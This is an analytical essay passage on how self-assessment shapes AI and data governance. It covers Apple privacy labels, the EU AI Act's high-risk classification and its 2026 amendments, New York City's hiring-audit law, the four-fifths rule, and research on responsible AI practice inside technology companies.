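In 2023 Apple also tried to make it easier for developers to report what third-party code collects by announcing privacy manifests, files in which the code's makers list that data. A study of 926,240 apps by Alsahdi and colleagues found that the share that had ever changed their labels rose from 2.9% in May 2023 to 5.2% in January 2024. The timing suggests that Apple's announcements prompted some developers to review their labels. By October 2024 the share was still under 6%, and it is unclear whether the new labels were better.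 In the broad categories of data listed, the labels of 11,596 apps moved closer to their privacy policies and those of 9,942 moved further away. For specific kinds of data, slightly more moved away than moved closer.

### Why developers felt sure

Almost all of the 19 developers whom Alsahdi and colleagues interviewed were confident that their labels matched what their apps did, although most had no formal way of checking. One said that "after it's approved by Apple we don't audit them ourselves". But Apple can approve an app without anyone verifying its label, so this developer was relying on an outside check that did not exist, which may be worse than knowing there is no check.

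In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who scored worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves most. They argued that these people lacked the skills they needed to notice their mistakes. Critics reply that, for statistical reasons, much of this pattern would appear even if they didn't lack those skills. Suppose everyone, whatever their ability, guesses that they did better than 60% of people. The bottom quarter, who on average did better than 12.5%, will overestimate themselves by 47.5 percentage points, and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by 27.5.

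The label studies did not rank developers by skill, so they cannot settle that dispute, but the errors can be explained without settling it. A developer who gives "linked" its everyday meaning gets no signal that anything is wrong, because the form accepts the answer, Apple publishes the label, and users rarely complain. Expertise may not prevent such mistakes either. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which even privacy experts varied widely in how they sorted examples of data sharing into set categories.

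### From facts to ethical judgements

Like privacy labels, ethics forms include some factual questions, such as who will receive the data. The label studies are most relevant to these questions. A team that does not know what its suppliers' code collects will get them wrong even if it answers sincerely. Answers to other questions, such as whether researchers can justify going without consent, cannot be checked in the way that a label can be checked against an app's network traffic.

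Many of the label errors arose because Apple gave ordinary words unusual meanings. An ethics form that used words in their ordinary senses would avoid those errors, so people who make factual mistakes on privacy labels would not necessarily do even worse on ethics. But the form might appear more reliable than it is, because vaguer questions have more defensible answers, and nobody can prove those answers wrong.

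An accurate label shows only that the developer described the data collection correctly. The developer of a hiring app could truthfully declare that the app collects applicants' home addresses for "app functionality", but the employer would still have to decide whether it is fair to rank applicants by how far away they live.

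## Laws that let developers classify their own systems

A legislature could settle some of the questions that ethics guidelines leave to practitioners. For example, it could forbid employers to rank applicants by how far away they live, and fine those who did. The main laws on hiring software in the European Union and New York City are less direct. They impose duties on companies for some systems and let the company responsible for a system decide, at least at first, whether the duties apply. Like a privacy label, this decision is a self-assessment, but a company that gets it wrong may be breaking the law.

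### Article 6 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, such as scraping faces from the web to build recognition databases. Among the systems it allows, "high-risk" ones face the strictest requirements. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

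Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an independent safety assessment. Others are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III of the Act lists these uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment heading includes systems for recruiting or selecting people.

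A provider may still decide that a system with a listed use is exempt. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they do not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
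- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling: automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability.

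A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. No authority has to approve the assessment beforehand.

### What changed in 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

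| | Original Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules apply to listed uses from | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules apply to regulated products from | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Provider must register an exempt system | Yes | Yes |
| Entry names the condition the provider relies on | Yes | Yes |
| Entry summarises the provider's reasons | Yes | No |
| Entry lists the EU countries where the system is available | Yes | No |

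According to the regulation, the delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which would set out in detail how providers can comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The new dates apply even if the remaining standards are late.

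Many older systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the company significantly changes the tool's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The European Commission wanted to abolish registration for exempt systems. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Parliament and the Council kept it after the EU's data protection bodies objected. But they shortened the registration entry. The earlier list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, would have required providers to give "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption. The current list, on the Commission's *Annex VIII* page, no longer includes that summary.

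A rejected applicant who looks up a hiring tool will therefore learn that its provider considers its work a narrow procedural task, but not why. The change saves providers little work, because they still have to write the full assessment. Outsiders lose much more than providers gain, because a journalist or competitor would need the reasons to challenge the claim. The UK Statistics Authority's reviewers, by comparison, rely on written justifications to question researchers' scores.

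### Sorting job applications, step by step

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, took comments until 23 July. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so providers have only the draft to guide them.

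Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications, scores each one against the job description and shows recruiters the best matches first. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), deciding whether this software is high-risk takes four steps.

1. The provider checks whether the intended use is on the list. Recruitment is. It makes no difference that a recruiter takes the final decision, because human involvement does not change what the software is for.
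2. The provider checks the four conditions. Scoring and ranking are not narrow procedural tasks under the draft, because they involve a value judgement. They are not preparatory either, because the software evaluates each applicant instead of supplying general information. No person has completed an assessment for it to improve or compare with earlier ones.
3. The provider checks for profiling. The software uses personal data to predict how well someone would suit a job, so it profiles applicants. This would rule out the exemption even if the software met one of the conditions.
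4. The provider concludes that the system is high-risk and prepares to meet the full set of duties.

Most readers would reach the same conclusion. The European Commission also gives examples for employment, several of which concern tools that a recruiter might use on the same applications.

| What the tool does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Gives recruiters a "top 5", which they may override | High-risk |
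| Searches websites and CV databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria, and makes a shortlist | High-risk |
| Checks applicants' backgrounds and gives each a risk score | High-risk, and profiling rules out the exemption |
| Confirms with an official register that an applicant is a qualified lawyer | Exempt |
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
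| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Helps a candidate adapt a CV to a vacancy | Not a listed use |

If the company removed the scores and sold the software as a searchable database, it would look like the exempt example, but that example does not mention the order of the results. A recruiter who searches for nurses with five years' experience might get 300 results, and the software has to put them in some order. Alphabetical order would be harmless, but most search software puts the best match first, which is a ranking.

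Careful readers could disagree about whether the database is still exempt. One could argue that it is, because the recruiter chose the search terms, every application remains available, and sorting by relevance is how searching works. Another could reply that few recruiters read 300 applications, so the software's sorting largely determines who gets considered. The case against exemption seems stronger, because the draft calls for a narrow reading of the exemption and treats the similar tool that makes shortlists as high-risk.

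The two readers would still disagree if the software switched to alphabetical order, because it would still have to decide who has five years' experience. If an applicant spent three years as a nurse and two as a care assistant, the software may leave them out of the results. The first reader would compare this to checking a lawyer's registration, which is a matter of fact. The second would say that the software has evaluated the applicant's ability to do the job, which is profiling. The draft is unclear on this point, which determines whether the company has to meet the full set of duties or write an assessment and fill in a short form.

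The Commission's staff may also have found the categories difficult. The database example describes the tool as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph of Article 6 on preparatory tasks. The error does not affect the result here, but a provider has to name the right condition in its registration.

The draft closes some loopholes. A provider cannot split a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules and exempt each one, because the modules count as a single system if together they materially influence a decision. The same applies to AI agents that work together. According to Paul Weiss, a company that sells a general-purpose system also cannot avoid the high-risk rules merely by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing or instructions make those uses foreseeable.

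### How often people cannot tell

The best-known attempt to count the hard cases is *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, a 2023 study by appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI. appliedAI classified 106 business systems under the draft Act and found 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Employment was among the areas with the most unclear cases.

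These figures are now mainly of historical interest because, at the time, legislators were still rewriting the exemption and the Commission had published no examples. The sample also did not represent all AI systems in use. The 40% figure is the share that one team found unclear. It does not measure how often two teams would disagree, since both might feel sure about the searchable database and give opposite answers.

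No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how accurately or consistently practitioners classify systems under the final Act. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries about their familiarity with ethics principles and government initiatives. Familiarity with the initiatives, particularly the AI Act, was the strongest predictor of familiarity with the principles. Responses also varied more within roles than between them, so a job title is a poor guide to what someone knows. But respondents reported their own familiarity, which may not reflect understanding, as with the iPhone developers who felt sure they understood "tracking". The survey also ran in August and September 2024, just after the Act came into force, and nearly half the respondents were in North America.

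Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by removing the answers from the Commission's examples and asking a few hundred practitioners to classify them. These examples are probably easier to classify than real products, so a high error rate would be worrying. To measure consistency on harder cases, the researchers could add systems with no official answer, such as the searchable database, and count how often people agree.

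### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions. They must notify candidates before using the tool, have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and publish a summary of the results.

For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 60% of one group and 40% of another, the second group's ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

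A tool falls under the law only if its output substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, as cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and references 30% each. The law applies because the score counts for more than either of the others. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law no longer applies, even though the same software is scoring the same people. Many employers do not use explicit weights. If a recruiter looks at both the score and the CV before deciding whom to interview, nobody else can tell which mattered more, and the recruiter may not know either.

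Under EU law, a provider cannot take a ranking tool out of the high-risk category by adding a human decision-maker, whereas in New York, whether the law applies can depend on how the recruiter uses the score. The same product could therefore be high-risk in the EU and outside the law in New York. The New York test is closer to what happens to applicants, but an outsider can check a product's instructions much more easily than how a recruiter weighed the score.

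### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied the law's effects by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The study cannot show how many of the 391 employers broke the law, even though only 18 published an audit. If only those 18 used a tool that met the definition, every covered employer had published its audit. If 200 did, only 9% had. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and those that decide it doesn't are not required to publish anything, including that decision. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an employer that has no such software from one that has it and is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Some reports may also have been online where the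 students did not find them.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common benchmark in discrimination cases. The tools may be unbiased, but an employer that sees a poor result also has a reason to reconsider how much weight it gives the tool's score, conclude that the law does not apply, and publish nothing. The published audits would then look good even if many tools were biased.

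The city's regulator did little to resolve the uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller audited its work in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The regulator relied mostly on complaints but had received only two about these tools. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the tools to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The regulator had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

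The auditors also worked largely from public information, so their findings are only "potential". Still, two sets of officials reviewed the same 32 companies and reached very different conclusions, which shows that even those who enforce the law have to use judgement in applying it. The low number of complaints is also unsurprising, because applicants usually learn that they were rejected but not that software scored them. The notice that would tell them comes from the employer, which also decides whether the law applies.

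The EU's register would fix part of this problem. A provider that claims the exemption still has to register its system, so its silence is more informative than a New York employer's. If a tool that ranks applicants is missing from the database after the rules take effect, something is probably wrong, unless the tool is so old that the rules don't apply to it. Companies that think their product is not AI or does not have a listed use don't have to register anything, so their silence will remain ambiguous.

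### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 benchmark comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, not a definition of discrimination. Smaller differences can still matter if they are statistically significant, and even a large difference may mean little when there are few applicants. For example, if an employer hires three of five applicants from one group and two of five from another, the ratio is 0.67, but one different choice in each group would reverse which group had the higher rate.

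The benchmark is part of disparate impact law, under which a practice can be illegal without intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised such liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. If a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

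In the earlier hiring example, the employer had 100 jobs and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Sixty applicants in one group and 40 in the other would succeed. Hiring everyone who would succeed gives a ratio of 0.67 and fails the four-fifths test, although the employer could defend the choice as job-related. Hiring 50 from each group gives a ratio of 1 but makes 20 errors. Hiring 55 and 45 gives a ratio of 0.82, which passes with ten errors.

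The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex, so an employer who aimed for 55 and 45 by deliberately lowering the cut-off for one group could be acting illegally. The four-fifths rule helps investigators decide where to look. A developer who treats it as a specification of fairness, and builds software to reach 0.8, has misunderstood it and may break another part of the same law.

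### A change of federal policy

Federal enforcement of this law changed quickly. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, published guidance on applying the four-fifths rule to hiring software. It removed the guidance from its website in January 2025. In April 2025 President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The EEOC then told staff to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

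An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and applicants can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a nationwide claim on behalf of applicants over 40 to proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software. It alleges that Workday's screening tools had a disparate impact on older people. States and cities also have their own laws, so an employer in New York may have to publish the ratio that federal agencies have orders not to pursue.

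The two sides disagree about what fairness requires, as defenders of the two hiring policies do. According to the executive order, disparate-impact liability pushes employers to consider race to balance their numbers. Supporters reply that, without the liability, an employer in a segregated city could rank applicants by commuting distance and escape challenge unless someone could prove a bad motive. Neither argument depends on technology, and a hiring team cannot settle the dispute by reading the statute more closely.

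The team has to build something while the dispute continues. The law still applies despite the 2025 change in federal enforcement. Software often outlasts an enforcement policy, and a later administration could reverse this one. It would be prudent to keep measuring selection rates and to record why each criterion is related to the job, since both would help in a private lawsuit whatever the federal agencies do.

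### The case for law over guidelines

The strongest reason to prefer law is that it binds companies that would ignore a guideline. A company that tests its hiring software for bias, and withdraws it if the results are bad, bears costs that a less careful competitor avoids. A legal duty imposes those costs on both companies. It also helps practitioners who want to do such work but cannot persuade their managers to pay for it.

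Penalties help enforce the duty only if they are large and likely enough to deter violations. Breaching the AI Act's high-risk rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the lower amount applies to smaller companies. Local Law 144 caps penalties at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. A large employer could reasonably fear a $500 fine less than the publicity from a bad audit, particularly when the regulator has received only two complaints.

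National authorities can also overrule a provider that calls its system exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, they can re-examine the system, reclassify it and order the provider to comply. A provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules faces a fine. That motive may be hard to prove, for the same reason that researchers struggle to tell dishonest privacy labels from mistaken ones. The written assessment should help, because it records what the provider thought before anyone objected.

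Relying on law does not remove the difficulty of applying principles. Legal terms such as "materially influence", "substantially assist" and "job-related" need interpretation, just as "fair" does. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias that could lead to discrimination, but does not specify what difference in selection rates is acceptable. A company may also come to treat compliance as its whole responsibility, as practitioners in the earlier survey seemed to do with data protection.

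But while companies that read a guideline on transparency differently can go on doing so indefinitely, an authority or a court can settle a disagreement about Article 6, and other companies can follow the decision. Such rulings gradually specify what the original text left open, much as Morley and colleagues expect legislation and courts to do for a constitution.

This process works only if cases reach someone who can decide them. The EU will have no rulings on the exemption for hiring tools until authorities begin to enforce the high-risk rules, and New York's experience suggests that waiting for complaints is a poor way to find cases. Regulators could instead pick a random sample of exempt systems from the register, request the written assessments and publish what they decide. Makers of searchable CV databases would learn more from even a few dozen published decisions than from another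 page of general guidance.

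## What 161 studies found inside technology companies

Guidelines, self-assessment forms and laws depend on people inside companies to act on them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies that asked such people about their work. The studies concern responsible AI, which means work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability in AI. Between 2019 and 2025, practitioners became more aware of this work and companies hired more specialists to do it, but practitioners kept reporting the same obstacles.

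### How the researchers chose the studies

Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew. They searched computer science databases and several broader ones, then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, study people who work on AI in industry, and use a method such as interviews, surveys or workshops. These criteria excluded papers that covered only public-sector developers and papers that presented a tool without studying the people who might use it. The search covered 2018 to August 2025, but the earliest qualifying papers date from 2019. Two-thirds of the 161 papers (107) appeared in 2023 or later.

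Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review therefore mostly summarizes what practitioners say about their work.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that met its criteria. They know the field well but were partly reviewing their own work. Most participants in the 161 studies were Western, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives two incompatible figures for the share of studies with American participants.

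The shortage of Asian participants affects what counts as awareness. One study compared technology workers in China and the United States. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese workers were more optimistic and saw it as a way to narrow regional income gaps. Deng and colleagues take this optimism as a sign of low awareness. But someone who expects AI to help poorer regions may have thought about fairness and reached a different conclusion.

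### More awareness and more specialists

The table summarises the changes that Deng and colleagues describe.

| | Studies up to 2022 | Studies from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work | Staff in many roles can explain why these matter |
| People doing the work | Mostly individual advocates | More specialists, such as responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts |
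| Fairness testing | Improvised, often after a public complaint | Routine in some companies, sometimes from the planning stage |
| Documentation | Often missing | Part of some practitioners' performance targets |
| Software tools | Many participants had never used them | More teams use them and adapt them to their own work |

In the earlier studies, some developers discovered bias "by happenstance" or discussed it informally with colleagues. In the later ones, some fairness specialists had set up regular testing procedures, and some developers tested out of habit.

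The evidence for greater awareness is weaker than the evidence for new roles and procedures. Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to the organisation, whether or not the person can do the work, so a practitioner could meet the definition after one company presentation. A larger share of practitioners considered fairness important in a 2024 survey than in a similar survey from 2019, but the two surveys had different samples. Another researcher avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people had begun to take AI ethics more seriously, but this finding still relies on their impressions.

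The trend may also partly reflect changes in whom researchers interview. Once companies employ fairness specialists, researchers can interview them, and they will naturally say that fairness matters. Other employees have also had several years to learn what their employers want to hear, and may answer accordingly.

Even a real rise in awareness would not show that practitioners make better decisions. The Royal Free's doctors knew that confidentiality mattered, and most of the app developers who filled in false privacy labels were trying to be accurate. Researchers could test this better by giving practitioners the same cases in different years and comparing their decisions. The experiment with the ACM code made a similar comparison, between people who had seen the code and people who had not.

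### Three persistent complaints

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack knowledge or training, and more than 120 report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. More than 100 report that policies, guidelines and tools are too abstract for the projects where people have to use them.

These complaints match three of the common explanations for why guidelines are hard to apply, which concern practitioners' knowledge, their organisations and the guideline texts. The counts cannot show which matters most. At least 81 papers report both missing knowledge and low priority (121 + 121 − 161), so the same studies often support more than one explanation. A paper also counts once whether its participants mentioned a problem briefly or talked mostly about it. Participants will also usually name some obstacles when researchers ask about them.

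Complaints that guidelines were too abstract were still common in 2024, when a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that companies struggled to use guidelines from the big technology firms. Those guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. They also rarely reflect differences between industries. For example, a bank may face limits on collecting the demographic data it needs to test for discrimination, while a hospital may have the data but be unable to share it with outside doctors who could interpret it.

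Researchers who study practitioners have recommended tailored guidance far more often than they have produced it. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development. (The list of these papers cites one twice, so the number may be 18.) One example is Farsight, which researchers designed with ten practitioners to help people spot possible harms while prototyping an application built on a language model. More such tools may exist, because the review excluded papers that presented a tool without studying practitioners.

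### Removing sex from the data

Some practitioners know that a system should be fair but choose a method that does not make it fair. In an earlier study, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) asked 11 practitioners to think aloud while building a model to predict which pupils needed tutoring. The data came from Portuguese secondary schools. All 11 had met fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit, a software package that measures bias and offers ways to reduce it.

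Nine of the 11 identified sex as a sensitive feature. Seven of these tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether other information in the data could stand in for what they had removed.

Removing a feature can also hide a real difference in need. Suppose a school has equal numbers of girls and boys with ten absences, and 50% of these girls later fail, compared with 30% of the boys. A model that uses absences but not sex will give them all a 40% risk. If the school tutors everyone whose predicted risk is above 45%, none of these girls will get tutoring, but all of them would if the model included sex. The school would still have to decide whether it should use sex this way, and in some settings the law may forbid it. But a team that deletes the data on sex altogether cannot check how its model treats girls.

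Choosing a measure of fairness causes similar trouble. IBM's toolkit offers more than 70 measures of bias, and some conflict. Disparate impact compares groups' selection rates, while equal opportunity compares those rates only among people who would succeed. In the earlier hiring example, hiring everyone who would succeed scores perfectly on equal opportunity but poorly on disparate impact. Hiring 50 people from each group instead makes the disparate impact score perfect but lowers the equal opportunity score.

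One of the reviewed studies found that many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A team that did this could defend either hiring policy. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe other engineers who wanted a number to aim for and, when an ethics specialist recommended a toolkit, asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer, because someone first had to decide what fairness meant for that product.

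Lack of time makes these mistakes more likely. Most of the 11 practitioners copied code directly from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to think through the consequences of choosing a particular measure or sensitive feature. They had about half an hour to explore two unfamiliar toolkits, so the study may have encouraged shortcuts. But participants said they would do the same at work, and 14 of 24 respondents to an accompanying survey said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

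Several participants wanted to consult teachers, lawyers or other experts, but the example code was much easier to reach. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues suggest that toolkits could warn users about common mistakes. A warning that appeared when someone deleted a sensitive column would probably help more than another fairness principle, because the person would see it as they made the mistake.

### Leaving harm to the next team

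Programmers divide large systems into modules so that each person can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. Widder and Nafus argue in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022) that this habit also shapes how developers think about responsibility. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but usually thought preventing it was someone else's job.

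One engineer built machine translation demonstrations from existing models and an existing software framework. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because it was open source. He also did not think it was his job to address bias in the translations, because people looked at the demonstrations mainly for their performance figures. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility.

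Other people in the chain had their own reasons. One participant, whose job was far removed from any final product, compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. The technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

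Each of these views is understandable, since nobody can foresee every use of a general tool, but together they can leave a gap in testing. Suppose a laboratory releases a language model, a software company uses it to rank job applicants, and an employer buys the product. The laboratory does not test the model on job applications because it does not sell hiring software. The software company assumes that the laboratory has dealt with bias and that the employer will check the results. The employer assumes that the product has been tested. As a result, nobody has compared selection rates for different groups of applicants, though all three may sincerely support fairness.

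The same thing happens within companies. A researcher who regularly talked to customers said that engineers usually filled in the ethics assessments, although someone who knew the customers might have done it better. Another team gave its first model card to a contractor. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment and adds that poor records make it hard to find out who could repair a fault, let alone who caused it.

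Some developers did act on their concerns. One team removed parts of its face-detection software that would have made it easy to adapt for identifying people. Another participant watched videos of garment workers whose day ran from six in the morning to nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realised that the system would record the workers' breaks as time spent doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. She recognised the problem because she had looked at the data, which her colleagues may not have done. But quietly delaying the work left the client free to hire someone else, and it gave her employer no rule for handling similar requests.

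Widder and Nafus suggest that customers could routinely ask suppliers whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it received decent pay. Each team could also add what it knows to a model card before passing the model on. These steps would give the next team better information, but someone would still need the authority to act on it.

### The case against the companies

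Companies' priorities may also explain much of the missing knowledge and abstract guidance. Staff learn little about fairness measures if nobody pays for training, and a general policy won't become specific guidance for a product if nobody has time to work out the details. On this view, better guidelines and courses will achieve little until companies change what they reward.

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Coworkers were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when any serious change would delay the launch. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a product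 launch.

Performance targets added to the problem. One intern's job was to find evidence that a platform would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its growth to prevent it. He never saw strong enough evidence. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. These reorganisations particularly hurt ethics staff, who had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships to get anything done.

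Ethics work carried considerable personal risk. One man who started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to blow the whistle, without protection, if a problem appeared near a launch. Many of the people Ali and colleagues contacted declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the study may be missing the most restrictive companies.

Critics go further and accuse companies of ethics washing, or looking responsible without changing what they sell. Some practitioners' comments support the charge. One of Widder and Nafus's participants said that using the terms "ethical" and "responsible" AI "could only help you" to win customers' trust. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) examined the websites of Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, and found that none named the staff, managers or board members accountable for responsible AI. Companies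 may have such people without naming them online, but then outsiders don't know whom to hold to account.

Defenders can point out that specialists now test products and that some companies have review boards and compulsory checks. Ali and colleagues also consider the ethics-washing charge too simple, because ethics staff sometimes get products changed. One of Widder and Nafus's participants reported that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. Giving up revenue is stronger evidence of commitment than publishing principles, although a company may do it to protect its reputation. Another participant thought his employer had dropped a customer for that reason, after the press reported how the customer was using the employer's software.

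A company's motive matters less to the people affected than whether the product changes. A company that tests its hiring software only to avoid bad publicity may still find and fix a bias, while sincere managers can create a review process that changes nothing. Deng and colleagues cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Employers set up formal procedures, and courts accepted these as evidence of good faith even when the underlying practices stayed the same.

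The review does not report how many ethics reviews had delayed, altered or stopped a product, a count that would help to settle the dispute. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that were never implemented. This shows that ignored advice is common, but the figure does not measure the share of recommendations that companies ignore.

The organisational explanation also has limits. Startups often struggle more than large companies because they have little money and no specialists, so the charge of ethics washing fits them poorly. No manager told the seven practitioners to remove sex from the school data. More time might have helped them find the mistake, but a hiring team with a year and full authority would still have to choose between its two fair policies.

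### The law as an argument for a budget

Practitioners often use the law to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI work. Deng and colleagues found that the GDPR had made European practitioners particularly aware of privacy. The prospect of the EU's AI Act led companies to write policies and hire staff before its main duties applied. Managers who resist a general appeal to fairness may still listen to a warning that the company could lose access to a market.

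This argument depends on managers believing that the law will take effect. The reviewed studies all predate the EU's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. A company that was preparing for the original deadline of August 2026 now has a reason to spend the money later. It is too early to know how many companies have delayed their spending.

Legal pressure can also encourage superficial compliance. Practitioners in several studies feared that documentation and fairness tests were becoming formalities. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found, instead of only requiring more documents. This is sensible, but judging a justification takes more skill than checking that a form is complete, so regulators would need expert staff too.

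### Generative AI and the studies since the review

Most of the 161 studies concern predictive models, such as those that score loan applicants, and not generative AI, which is harder to test for fairness. When a program ranks applicants, a team can compare the selection rates of different groups. But a chatbot that writes a paragraph about each applicant might describe equally qualified people in subtly different tones, which no single number can measure. Practitioners in recent studies struggled to say what a fair output would be, or which groups an output might affect.

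Generative AI also lengthens the chain of suppliers. The company that trains a general model may not see how customers use it, while the company that builds the final product knows little about the training data. Deng and colleagues found no substantial body of research on how laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind handle these problems internally, and they call for more studies.

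*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why a company that is legally responsible for an AI system it uses may not know about the system's risks. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks appear only when components from several suppliers work together. The paper recommends that the company using the system remain mainly responsible, but that regulators also give suppliers duties based on what they know and control. In the hiring example, the employer would still answer for its decisions, but the software company would have to disclose any bias it had found.

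Two other recent studies suggest that the older complaints persist. Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners for a doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm*. Many of them described weak enforcement of ethical standards, and the dissertation also found that organisations put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. Nine people cannot represent the industry, but their accounts closely resemble those in the larger review.

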